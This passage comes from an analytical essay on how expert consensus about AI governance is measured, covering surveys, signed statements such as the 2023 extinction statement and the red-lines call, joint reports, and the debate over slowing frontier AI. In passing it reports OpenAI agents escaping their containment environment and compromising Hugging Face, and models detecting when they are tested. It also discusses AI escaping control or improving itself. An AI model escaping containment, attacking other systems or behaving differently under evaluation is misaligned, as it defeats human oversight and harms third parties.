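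The method favors problems that a modest grant can help to solve, so a government with a billion dollars to spend would have good reason to ignore the 44th place it gave to controlling who can access a model's parameters. Controlling access scored 4.75 for importance, higher than monitoring agents, but only 2.75 for tractability.

O'Brien and colleagues also published how much the ratings varied. Raters agreed most about finding hidden abilities in models, which also had the most raters, at 16, and disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be mathematically verified. The average importance rating for that second area was 3.92, close to "agree", but it hides a split among the 12 raters. The published average and variance are possible only if seven or eight of them strongly agreed that the work was important and three or four disagreed.

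Twenty-nine of the 105 areas received no score because too few people rated them. They included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and one was research on auditing mechanisms. Hardly anyone who answered the survey claimed to know about these 29 areas, so their absence from the ranking doesn't mean that experts thought them unimportant.

The published list of the 15 most promising areas is also in some doubt. The researchers say every area on it averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two averaged only 3.86 and 3.5 on tractability.

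Respondents in this survey rated each area separately and did not have to choose between areas. The researchers then created the ranking by multiplying the ratings. All but one of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of broad optimism, but it is weak evidence that respondents would fund the same things, because people who specialize in a subject usually think it is worth funding.

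### The 2022 survey of governance goals

An older survey came closer to asking about policy. In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it considered knowledgeable about "longtermist" AI governance, which focuses on how AI could affect humanity's long-term future. Of these, 107 (47 percent) responded. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey because people working on AI governance were unsure what they should try to achieve.

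In Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. They also described their overall plan for managing powerful AI, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe, and predicted when AI would transform society. An "intermediate goal" was more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but less specific than a particular project. The survey's example from global health was developing a cheaper malaria vaccine.

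Asking about funding was useful because it can reveal goals that some experts consider harmful, which a list of sensible-sounding practices is unlikely to do. Hardly anyone objects to making companies more careful in principle, but someone who thinks a goal would backfire has a clear reason to oppose paying for it. Respondents still didn't have to choose between goals, because they could welcome funding for all 53.

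The public announcement of March 2023 doesn't name the goals respondents favored, disputed or considered harmful. Rethink Priorities put a summary of the results in a separate folder that readers had to ask to see. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept its policy on sharing the contents. These limits made the survey less useful as public evidence of what experts agree on, even if the people who commissioned it learned a lot.

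The answers would be a poor guide to current priorities in any case. A member of the team noted in a comment under *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* that the survey came before ChatGPT and that later events had greatly changed the work to be done. Respondents in 2022 were also judging goals before most governments had shown much interest in advanced AI, so a goal that seemed hopeless then might have become achievable a year later.

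### From risks to policies

These studies deal with different kinds of things, and most of them did not require a choice.

| Study | What experts judged | Did they have to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, severity | 24 risks | No |
| Saeri and colleagues, top concerns | 24 risks | Yes, up to three |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 105 areas of technical research | No |
| Rethink Priorities | 53 goals for AI governance | No |
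| The 2024 survey on systemic risks | 27 governance measures | Yes, up to ten |

A list of risks doesn't show which policies experts would put first. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that summarizes the Delphi study, says the experts pointed to three implications: stronger controls, enforceable rules in place of reliance on voluntary action, and international coordination on some risks. But the panel did not rate any of these. The researchers drew these conclusions themselves, based on the size of the risks and the idea that a company that slows down for safety loses ground to its competitors. Many panelists did put their names to a paper that makes similar arguments, but that doesn't show how many would put a new law ahead of, say, compulsory insurance.

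MIT notes that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most established approaches to risk management. Someone who trusts the estimates therefore has good reason to want stronger controls than voluntary promises. However, a severe risk isn't automatically the best place to spend a regulator's next dollar or hour. Suppose one risk has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the best available policy would cut that to 19 percent. A second risk has a 10 percent chance, and a cheap rule would cut that to 5 percent. A government that followed the risk ranking would start with the first risk, where it would do less good.

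Of the studies in the table, only the 2024 survey on systemic risks made experts choose among governance measures. They chose risk assessment, audits and incident reporting most often. This gives mild support to the view that experts share a core set of priorities, but the survey counted every choice equally. An audit counted the same whether it was an expert's tenth choice or the one measure they would have given up all the others to get.

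Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical different measures would be. That would help, but a simple ranking of single measures could mislead because some depend on others. For example, regulators need audits to produce findings they can act on, and auditors may need whistleblowers to know where to look. It would be better to ask experts which measures a government should adopt together in its first year, given a fixed budget and a fixed number of qualified staff.

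## What signed statements and joint reports show about agreement

People who dislike a proposal in a survey can mark "strongly disagree" and be counted, but people who dislike a signed statement can only leave it unsigned, which looks the same as never having heard of it. Signed statements are still probably the best-known evidence that experts agree about AI, because famous names attract more attention than average survey ratings.

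### What a signature records

A signature doesn't show why someone endorsed a text. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) had to interview early signatories of a letter calling for a pause in AI development to learn why they had signed.

A list of signatories also doesn't show what share of people agreed to sign, because readers don't know how many were invited. An outsider can try to estimate support by comparing the list with a wider population. The University College London team that surveyed AI researchers in 2024 found 165,226 people who had recently posted AI papers, and a thousand signatures from that group would be 0.6 percent of it. The other 99.4 percent don't necessarily disagree, since most may never have seen the text and some may have employers who discourage signing.

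Organizers can get more signatures by changing the text. A commenter under *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes the usual method as revising a draft until none of the intended signatories has a major objection. Every extra claim gives people another reason to refuse. Suppose 90 percent of experts accept any given claim, and their opinions on different claims are unrelated. Out of 100 experts, 90 would sign a statement containing one claim, 81 would sign one containing two, and 53 would sign one containing six. Vague wording attracts more signatures, much as abstract statements probably raised agreement in the 2023 survey.

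### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to CIO Dive, more than 300 people had signed by the time it was published, but nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had done so.

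The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes its aims as making it easier to talk about the most severe risks and creating "common knowledge" that many experts took them seriously. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at the time that many people had such concerns in private.

The statement did this well without measuring what share of scientists agreed. A few dozen serious scientists who worry about extinction are enough to refute the claim that none do, however many others stay silent.

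The statement shows much less about how large the signatories thought the risk was or what they wanted done. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer to one version of the question about extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent. A researcher who gave that answer could sign as sincerely as one who put the chance at 90 percent. One signatory might want a ban on frontier AI, another might want more money for safety research, and a third might want their own company to develop advanced AI first because they trust it more than its rivals. Popular Science quotes a critic who dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype". The signatures can't settle that dispute, because the text required nothing of any company.

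Researchers have since asked groups of known size about the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares three of these groups.

| Group | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk on AI risk, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people, after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

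These respondents were not a sample of AI policy experts, and AI improved greatly between the first poll and the last. Still, agreement with the same sentence ranged from about 40 to 96 percent depending on who was asked and when, whereas the center's list includes only people who agreed with it.

### The 2026 statement on Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass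 power. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

The list of signatories is unusually mixed, even though a text with that many claims might appeal only to a narrow group. The roughly ninety names on the website at its launch include three leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed this time, as did the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury and the head of the Authors Guild. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

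This mix of signatories is more informative than the same number from one camp, because people with opposite goals have fewer biases in common. If only pause campaigners had signed, a reader could attribute the criticism to their opposition to every frontier company, but that wouldn't explain why Verdon signed.

However, people who criticize the same target can want opposite policies, and the phrase "self-serving regulation" can suit both sides. According to Constantin, the center accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills when it announced the statement, but the statement does not specify the direction of the lobbying. A safety campaigner can read the phrase as a complaint that Anthropic wants weak rules, while an accelerationist can read it as a complaint that Anthropic wants burdensome rules to hold back its competitors.

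The final call to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power is just as open to interpretation. Readers might respond by refusing to buy the shares, turning down a job, or asking a legislator to intervene. One of the charges bears on governance. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and a person who objects to that has a reason to want legal duties in place of voluntary promises, though the signatories didn't ask for legal duties.

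The list can't show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The website's introduction describes all the companies as racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. Many signatories also have no obvious expertise in how AI companies behave. The launch list includes at least ten mathematicians, eight philosophers, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal, and members of the public can add their names online.

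Some signatories have ties to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded it, and the organizers of a separate campaign for international AI rules list Hendrycks as an xAI adviser. These ties don't make the accusations false. Whether they are true depends on what Anthropic has done, and a thousand signatures add almost nothing to the evidence of that.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, both signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. So did Hendrycks, who three and a half years later organized a statement against their company. All the signers agreed that extinction risk was a global priority, but the sentence did not cover whether a company that takes the risk seriously should be building frontier AI.

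### Statements that name measures

Some signed texts are much more specific. Since 2023, a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety has brought together scientists from China, North America, Europe and Singapore, along with some governance experts and company staff. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting, and the nonprofit Safe AI Forum supports the series. The table draws on the organizers' summaries in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

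| Meeting | What the participants called for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No development of AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction, or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for emergencies, a framework for proving that systems are safe, and research on verifying safety claims |
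| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations, red teaming and monitoring; global red lines that outsiders can verify; AI that is safe by design |

The signatories include Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and staff of the Chinese companies ByteDance and Zhipu AI. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement.

Several of the Venice participants' demands match the core practices in the 2023 survey. They wanted incident reporting, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, and independent audits, according to a summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They also went well beyond those practices by asking that developers show their national authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, and by suggesting that market access depend on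 meeting global standards. Respondents to the 2023 survey were lukewarm even about notifying the state before a release.

The dialogues are good evidence that prominent scientists in China and the West can agree on specific prohibitions. They are weaker evidence about experts in general, because the participants are a small group and many of them take part more than once. According to the organizers' list, 47 people account for the 78 signatures on the first three statements, and 11 of them signed all three. The Beijing and Venice statements are therefore not fully separate confirmations, since some of the same people signed both. Four of the 47 work for the Safe AI Forum itself.

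The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has a broader list of signatories and a vaguer text. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award recipients and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include former leaders of Colombia, Ireland, Italy and Peru, members of the European Parliament, scientists at Chinese universities, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organizers invite people "of significant standing or achievement" and check each submission before publishing it.

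The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They don't specify the lines. The campaign's website offers ten examples, six on how people use AI and four on what AI systems can do:

- giving AI control over nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- letting AI pass as human without disclosure
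- sexual abuse material involving children, and AI that manipulates them
- manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion
- uncontrolled release of AI that can attack critical infrastructure
- AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction
- AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorization
- AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it

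The website also describes possible enforcement through licensing, compulsory audits and an international inspection body. But the organizers caution that the campaign doesn't focus on endorsing any specific line, and that their answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The economist Joseph Stiglitz's signature therefore shows that he wants governments to agree on some red lines, but not that he would ban self-improving AI.

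It makes sense to leave the lines open, since diplomats and technical experts would have to negotiate the definitions anyway. The organizers see signs that people would agree on the lines. They held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six kinds of danger, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, "surfaced independently" at each one. "Independently" seems too strong, because one campaign convened all the workshops and had already published a list of dangers.

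### How joint reports reach their wording

Contributors to a joint report can ask for changes to its wording, while people asked to sign a finished statement usually can't. The report's writers therefore have an incentive to soften any sentence that a contributor objects to.

The best-known example grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the governments attending asked for a regular scientific report. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one person to an advisory panel. Governments could comment, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

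The United States backed the first report in 2025, but in 2026 it commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Bengio, who confirmed this in remarks quoted by Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), called the refusal largely symbolic. The refusal was noticeable because the governments that had taken part before were known, whereas a scientist can decline to sign an open letter without anyone noticing. It doesn't show which findings American officials disputed, if any.

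The report is meant to gather scientific evidence for policymakers, not to recommend policies, so its writers can agree about what a test shows without agreeing on what a government should do. For example, the 2026 edition covers evidence that some frontier models can detect when someone is testing them. That makes test results less trustworthy, but one reader might conclude that companies need stricter audits and another that governments shouldn't base laws on tests.

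Experts who accept the same statement often still disagree about the issue it covers. The 2025 edition reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open models by how much the models add to existing dangers, known as their "marginal" risk. Experts still disagreed about how large that risk was. Agreeing on how to judge it is progress, but a headline about "consensus on open models" would be badly misleading.

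The 2026 Singapore Consensus is about research and came out of a meeting on May 18 and 19 with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The first edition, in 2025, drew on a similar number of experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The contributors include people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as staff of government safety institutes. The lead writers based their draft partly on the International AI Safety Report, sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

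The contributors agreed on four broad areas of research:

- assessing the risks of AI systems
- developing systems that are trustworthy and secure
- monitoring and controlling systems after release
- making society more resilient to misuse and failures

They added the fourth as a separate area in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. This brings them closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want resilience at the center of policy, though the contributors see it as an addition to controls on AI systems, not a replacement. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

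The contributors deliberately left policy research out of the document. They ask for stronger incentives and accountability so that companies adopt good practices, but they don't choose between, say, a licensing law and a liability law. Perhaps most useful for the debate about governance measures, they describe AI auditing as "still immature", with many unsolved problems in planning, conducting and reporting audits. An expert can strongly support third-party audits while believing that nobody yet knows how to do them well.

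The document gives no count of objections. Its format also makes objections less likely, because the writers can often satisfy an unhappy contributor by adding a topic. A section for policymakers covers seven subjects, from biological weapons to mental health, without ranking them. Someone who cares mostly about pandemics and someone who cares mostly about vulnerable users can both endorse it, much as respondents to the 2023 survey could support all fifty practices.

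These reports and statements also share many authors. Seven of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee, including Bengio, Russell and Yao, signed both the call for red lines and at least one statement from the International Dialogues. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The consistency of these influential scientists makes their own opinions clear, but four documents with overlapping contributors are much weaker evidence of a general consensus than four documents by unconnected groups would be.

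### A proposal modeled on the UN's climate panel

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that policymakers lack any serious process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. He separates three tasks that people often confuse: producing evidence, synthesizing it, and getting experts to work through it until they reach general agreement. Thousands of papers produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report synthesizes it. In October 2025 he proposed that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, take on the third task. More than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024, and he thinks it is broad enough to include most kinds of AI researcher and reputable enough to speak for them.

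His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. As Bommasani describes it, the panel's process works like this:

1. Governments and organizations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines, institutions and gender.
2. The authors meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement through argument, without voting.
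3. Where they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods. They can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.
4. Outside reviewers examine the drafts in several rounds.
5. Governments edit a short summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

Most texts about AI lack the third step. Readers of an IPCC report can tell which findings the authors consider nearly certain and which divide them.

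Bommasani suggests starting with inexpensive trials at NeurIPS: a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys before and after. The surveys would help most with the missing denominator, since the organizers would know how many people attended and how many answered. He would begin with two technical questions whose answers regulators already depend on: which tests of AI models are valid enough to use in law, and how to decide which models a law covers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, applied reporting duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

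Some AI researchers will object that policy is none of a scientific conference's business, to which Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already invites papers on regulation. He would also limit the process to questions that depend heavily on science, leaving out whether governments should regulate AI at all. This is reasonable, but it restricts what a consensus could show. NeurIPS could establish that researchers trust a particular test, while AI policy experts and legislators would still decide whether companies should have to pass it.

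Bommasani gives two replies to the objection that AI researchers are too divided to reach consensus. The first is that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only after years of work. The second is that people with opposed views can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce an uncertainty. The first reply is weaker because climate scientists could compare their models with temperature records, whereas much of the dispute about AI concerns events that have never happened.

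Bommasani also acknowledges that AI companies help fund NeurIPS and employ many of its leaders and attendees, so they could influence a consensus about their own regulation. He thinks the conference can manage this with rules like those it uses for conflicts of interest in peer review, though a company has far more at stake in a law than in one paper. He also notes that critics of the IPCC have argued that the search for consensus pushes authors toward expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. This would be a serious weakness in a process about AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and a text that everyone could accept might leave out the dangers that some of them consider most important.

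The UN now has a scientific panel for AI. Bommasani wrote most of his proposal before the panel existed and set it aside in a footnote because its function was unclear. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The summary is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, which is also how the IPCC describes its work. The red lines campaign hopes the panel will publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable, which would bring the panel closer to judging specific measures.

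Any international panel will also have to serve governments whose priorities differ from those of the experts. Organizers of a global dialogue on AI in summer 2026 received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most groups that took part ranked safety first. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use or oversee AI.

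## Whether frontier AI development should be slowed

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, which audits and incident reporting don't require. It is probably the governance measure that divides experts most, and the one on which opinion seems to have moved furthest. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign a March 2023 letter asking for a pause, but by September 2026, chief executives of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

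People use "slowing AI" for at least four proposals:

- A temporary pause: companies stop training more capable models for a fixed period or until they meet some condition.
- Limits on automated AI research: companies keep developing AI, but a law or an agreement restricts how fast they can use AI to build its successors.
- A ban on superintelligence: nobody may build AI far more capable than any human, but work on lesser systems continues.
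- Tools for slowing down later: governments and companies develop ways to monitor and limit progress, without deciding to use them.

Someone can support one of these and oppose another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers the risk from current models low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams. A person with those beliefs has little reason to want today's models withdrawn but a very strong reason to want controls on how companies build the next ones.

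### Three public requests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

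In October 2025 the same institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement makes expert consensus a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't define it. AI researchers could reach 75 percent agreement many years before they reach 95 percent, and it isn't clear whether the AI companies' own researchers would count. A ban of this kind also wouldn't slow AI development until someone came close to building superintelligence.

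Employees of frontier AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

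Fortune (2026) describes the worry behind the statement as a combination of AI that designs its own successors and AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. The combination is worse than either risk alone because an unnoticed flaw in one model could shape the next several.

Asking for tools is much weaker than asking for a slowdown. The US government could grant the request in full while every company continued at full speed, since the statement sets no date, speed limit or trigger. Signatories also don't have to think today's pace is too fast. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of needing a slowdown in 2028 can sensibly want governments to start on the tools now, because developing them would take longer than a week. A firm opponent of slowing down still has reason not to sign, since governments are more likely to use a power once they have the means.

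The website lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In a copy of the list saved on July 28 (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24 percent) were anonymous. The list doesn't show how many of the signatories' colleagues declined to sign.

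The signatories' comments, made in a personal capacity, suggest they want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, referred only to a "possible need for coordination mechanisms" and wanted companies to start designing them before the government gets involved. Edward Hughes, another signatory, is chief scientist of Inherent. 杨's *AI面临失控？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists Inherent among the startups attracting investment in self-improving AI, so signing was evidently compatible with working toward it.

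That same month, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, went further than the companies and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports that the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

### The calls of September 2026

At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored slower AI development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). In June, Anthropic urged AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

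In August, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, though this was a pause by only one company.

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped companies would make a habit of slowing down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and it was aiming to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years.

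Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within a week, chief executives of AI companies had called for international cooperation to slow development and set safety standards (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*). At the end of the month, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a further warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world was not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion".

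The chief executives went further than the July statement because they wanted a slowdown, not just the means for one. But most of the pressure was on others to act. Axios describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. A company's promise to slow down if everyone else does may be sincere, but it doesn't require the company to slow down until everyone else agrees.

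### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded that technology companies have long announced one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require third-party audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Bores's example is good because experts support audits far more consistently than slowing down, and a company that opposes compulsory audits can't easily explain why it would accept a compulsory limit on its research.

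A slowdown that applied to every company could also protect the leading ones from competitors. Suppose one company is 12 months ahead of another and both are advancing at the same rate. If both halve their speed, the follower needs 24 months instead of 12 to reach the leader's current position. If only the leader halves its speed, the follower catches up after 24 months and then moves ahead.

The same arithmetic explains why the American and Chinese governments can both object. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was picturing a slowdown that only American companies observe. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that in China the companies' calls were criticized as a "Cold War tactic". That charge makes most sense if the slowdown would bind everyone and preserve America's lead, so the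 two objections can't both be right about the same agreement.

Bessent's point is strong against a pause by American companies alone but weaker against the July request for international tools that would let each country check what the other is doing. Those tools don't exist yet, however, and the companies have strong incentives to keep racing. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that these incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

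Enforcement could also require a great deal of surveillance. Inspectors can find a giant data center, but automated AI research is software that may run on the same machines as a company's ordinary services, so limiting it would require inspectors to know what the machines were doing. Some AI researchers, in interviews described below, thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable degree of surveillance. This objection applies least to pausing the largest training runs and most to limiting automated research, which the July signatories want to be able to pace.

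### What AI researchers and the public say about speed

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 38.4 percent preferred faster progress, 34.7 percent slower and 26.9 percent the current speed. More chose "much faster" (15.6 percent) than "much slower" (4.8 percent). The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would remove a tenth of five years' progress, so many of the 29.9 percent who chose "somewhat slower" may have wanted no more of a slowdown than that.

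Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This sensibly separated their views on speed from their views on competition, but it also means a researcher could choose "slower" and still agree with Bessent that America shouldn't slow down unless China does.

Of the about 20,000 people invited to take the survey, 2,778 (14 percent) responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the survey framed its questions about extinction. The question about speed seems fairer, since it offered equal numbers of faster and slower options. But because so many people didn't respond, a gap of less than four points can't show whether more AI researchers in general preferred faster or slower development.

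In the University College London survey of June 2024, four in ten respondents said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said it should be, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone content with the current speed would also reject "as quickly as possible", so the four in ten may not all have wanted a slowdown. In the AI Impacts survey, which used a different question, 61.6 percent chose either the current speed or a slower one.

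*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The earlier figure of 34.7 percent came from a different survey, so the increase isn't a measured trend, though a shift would be unsurprising after a year in which AI took over much of the coding at leading companies and OpenAI's agents broke into another firm. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies, so the majority could include hardly anyone who wants to stop. Before relying on the figure, a policymaker would need to know who the researchers were, how many of those invited replied, and whether the question mentioned China or the downsides of waiting.

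The American public seems more worried about the speed of AI development than researchers were in 2023. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. People who think AI is developing too fast may not support a law to slow it, and respondents didn't have to choose between these goals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a September poll, reports that Americans want to slow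 AI development but not stop it, two positions that the phrase "slowing or stopping" combines.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey of safety and governance specialists | 51 specialists, about half of them company staff | Companies should pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92% agreed, 4% disagreed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The rate of progress that would make them most optimistic | 38.4% faster, 26.9% current, 34.7% slower |
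| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | More than 4,000 AI researchers | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 29% in favor, about 40% against |
| The survey reported by Sandle, 2026 | AI researchers | Slowing or stopping frontier development | More than half in favor |
| The poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

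The first two rows date from the same year, yet one suggests near-unanimous support for a pause and the other an even split. The results differ partly because the first survey leaned toward people who work on AI safety, and partly because it asked about stopping only once a model had become "sufficiently" dangerous. Almost anyone can agree to that, including people who expect no model to reach that point.

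### Twenty-five interviews on automated AI research

Interviews can explain why people who fear the same thing disagree about slowing down, which survey percentages don't. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

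Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify every other risk, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that the first company or country to automate research would gain a permanent lead.

The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers as a whole. The team invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk for most of an hour about an "intelligence explosion" are likely to take the idea seriously. Seven participants had written papers on such subjects, and the team found ten through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. The paper calls the participants "leading researchers", but five were PhD students.

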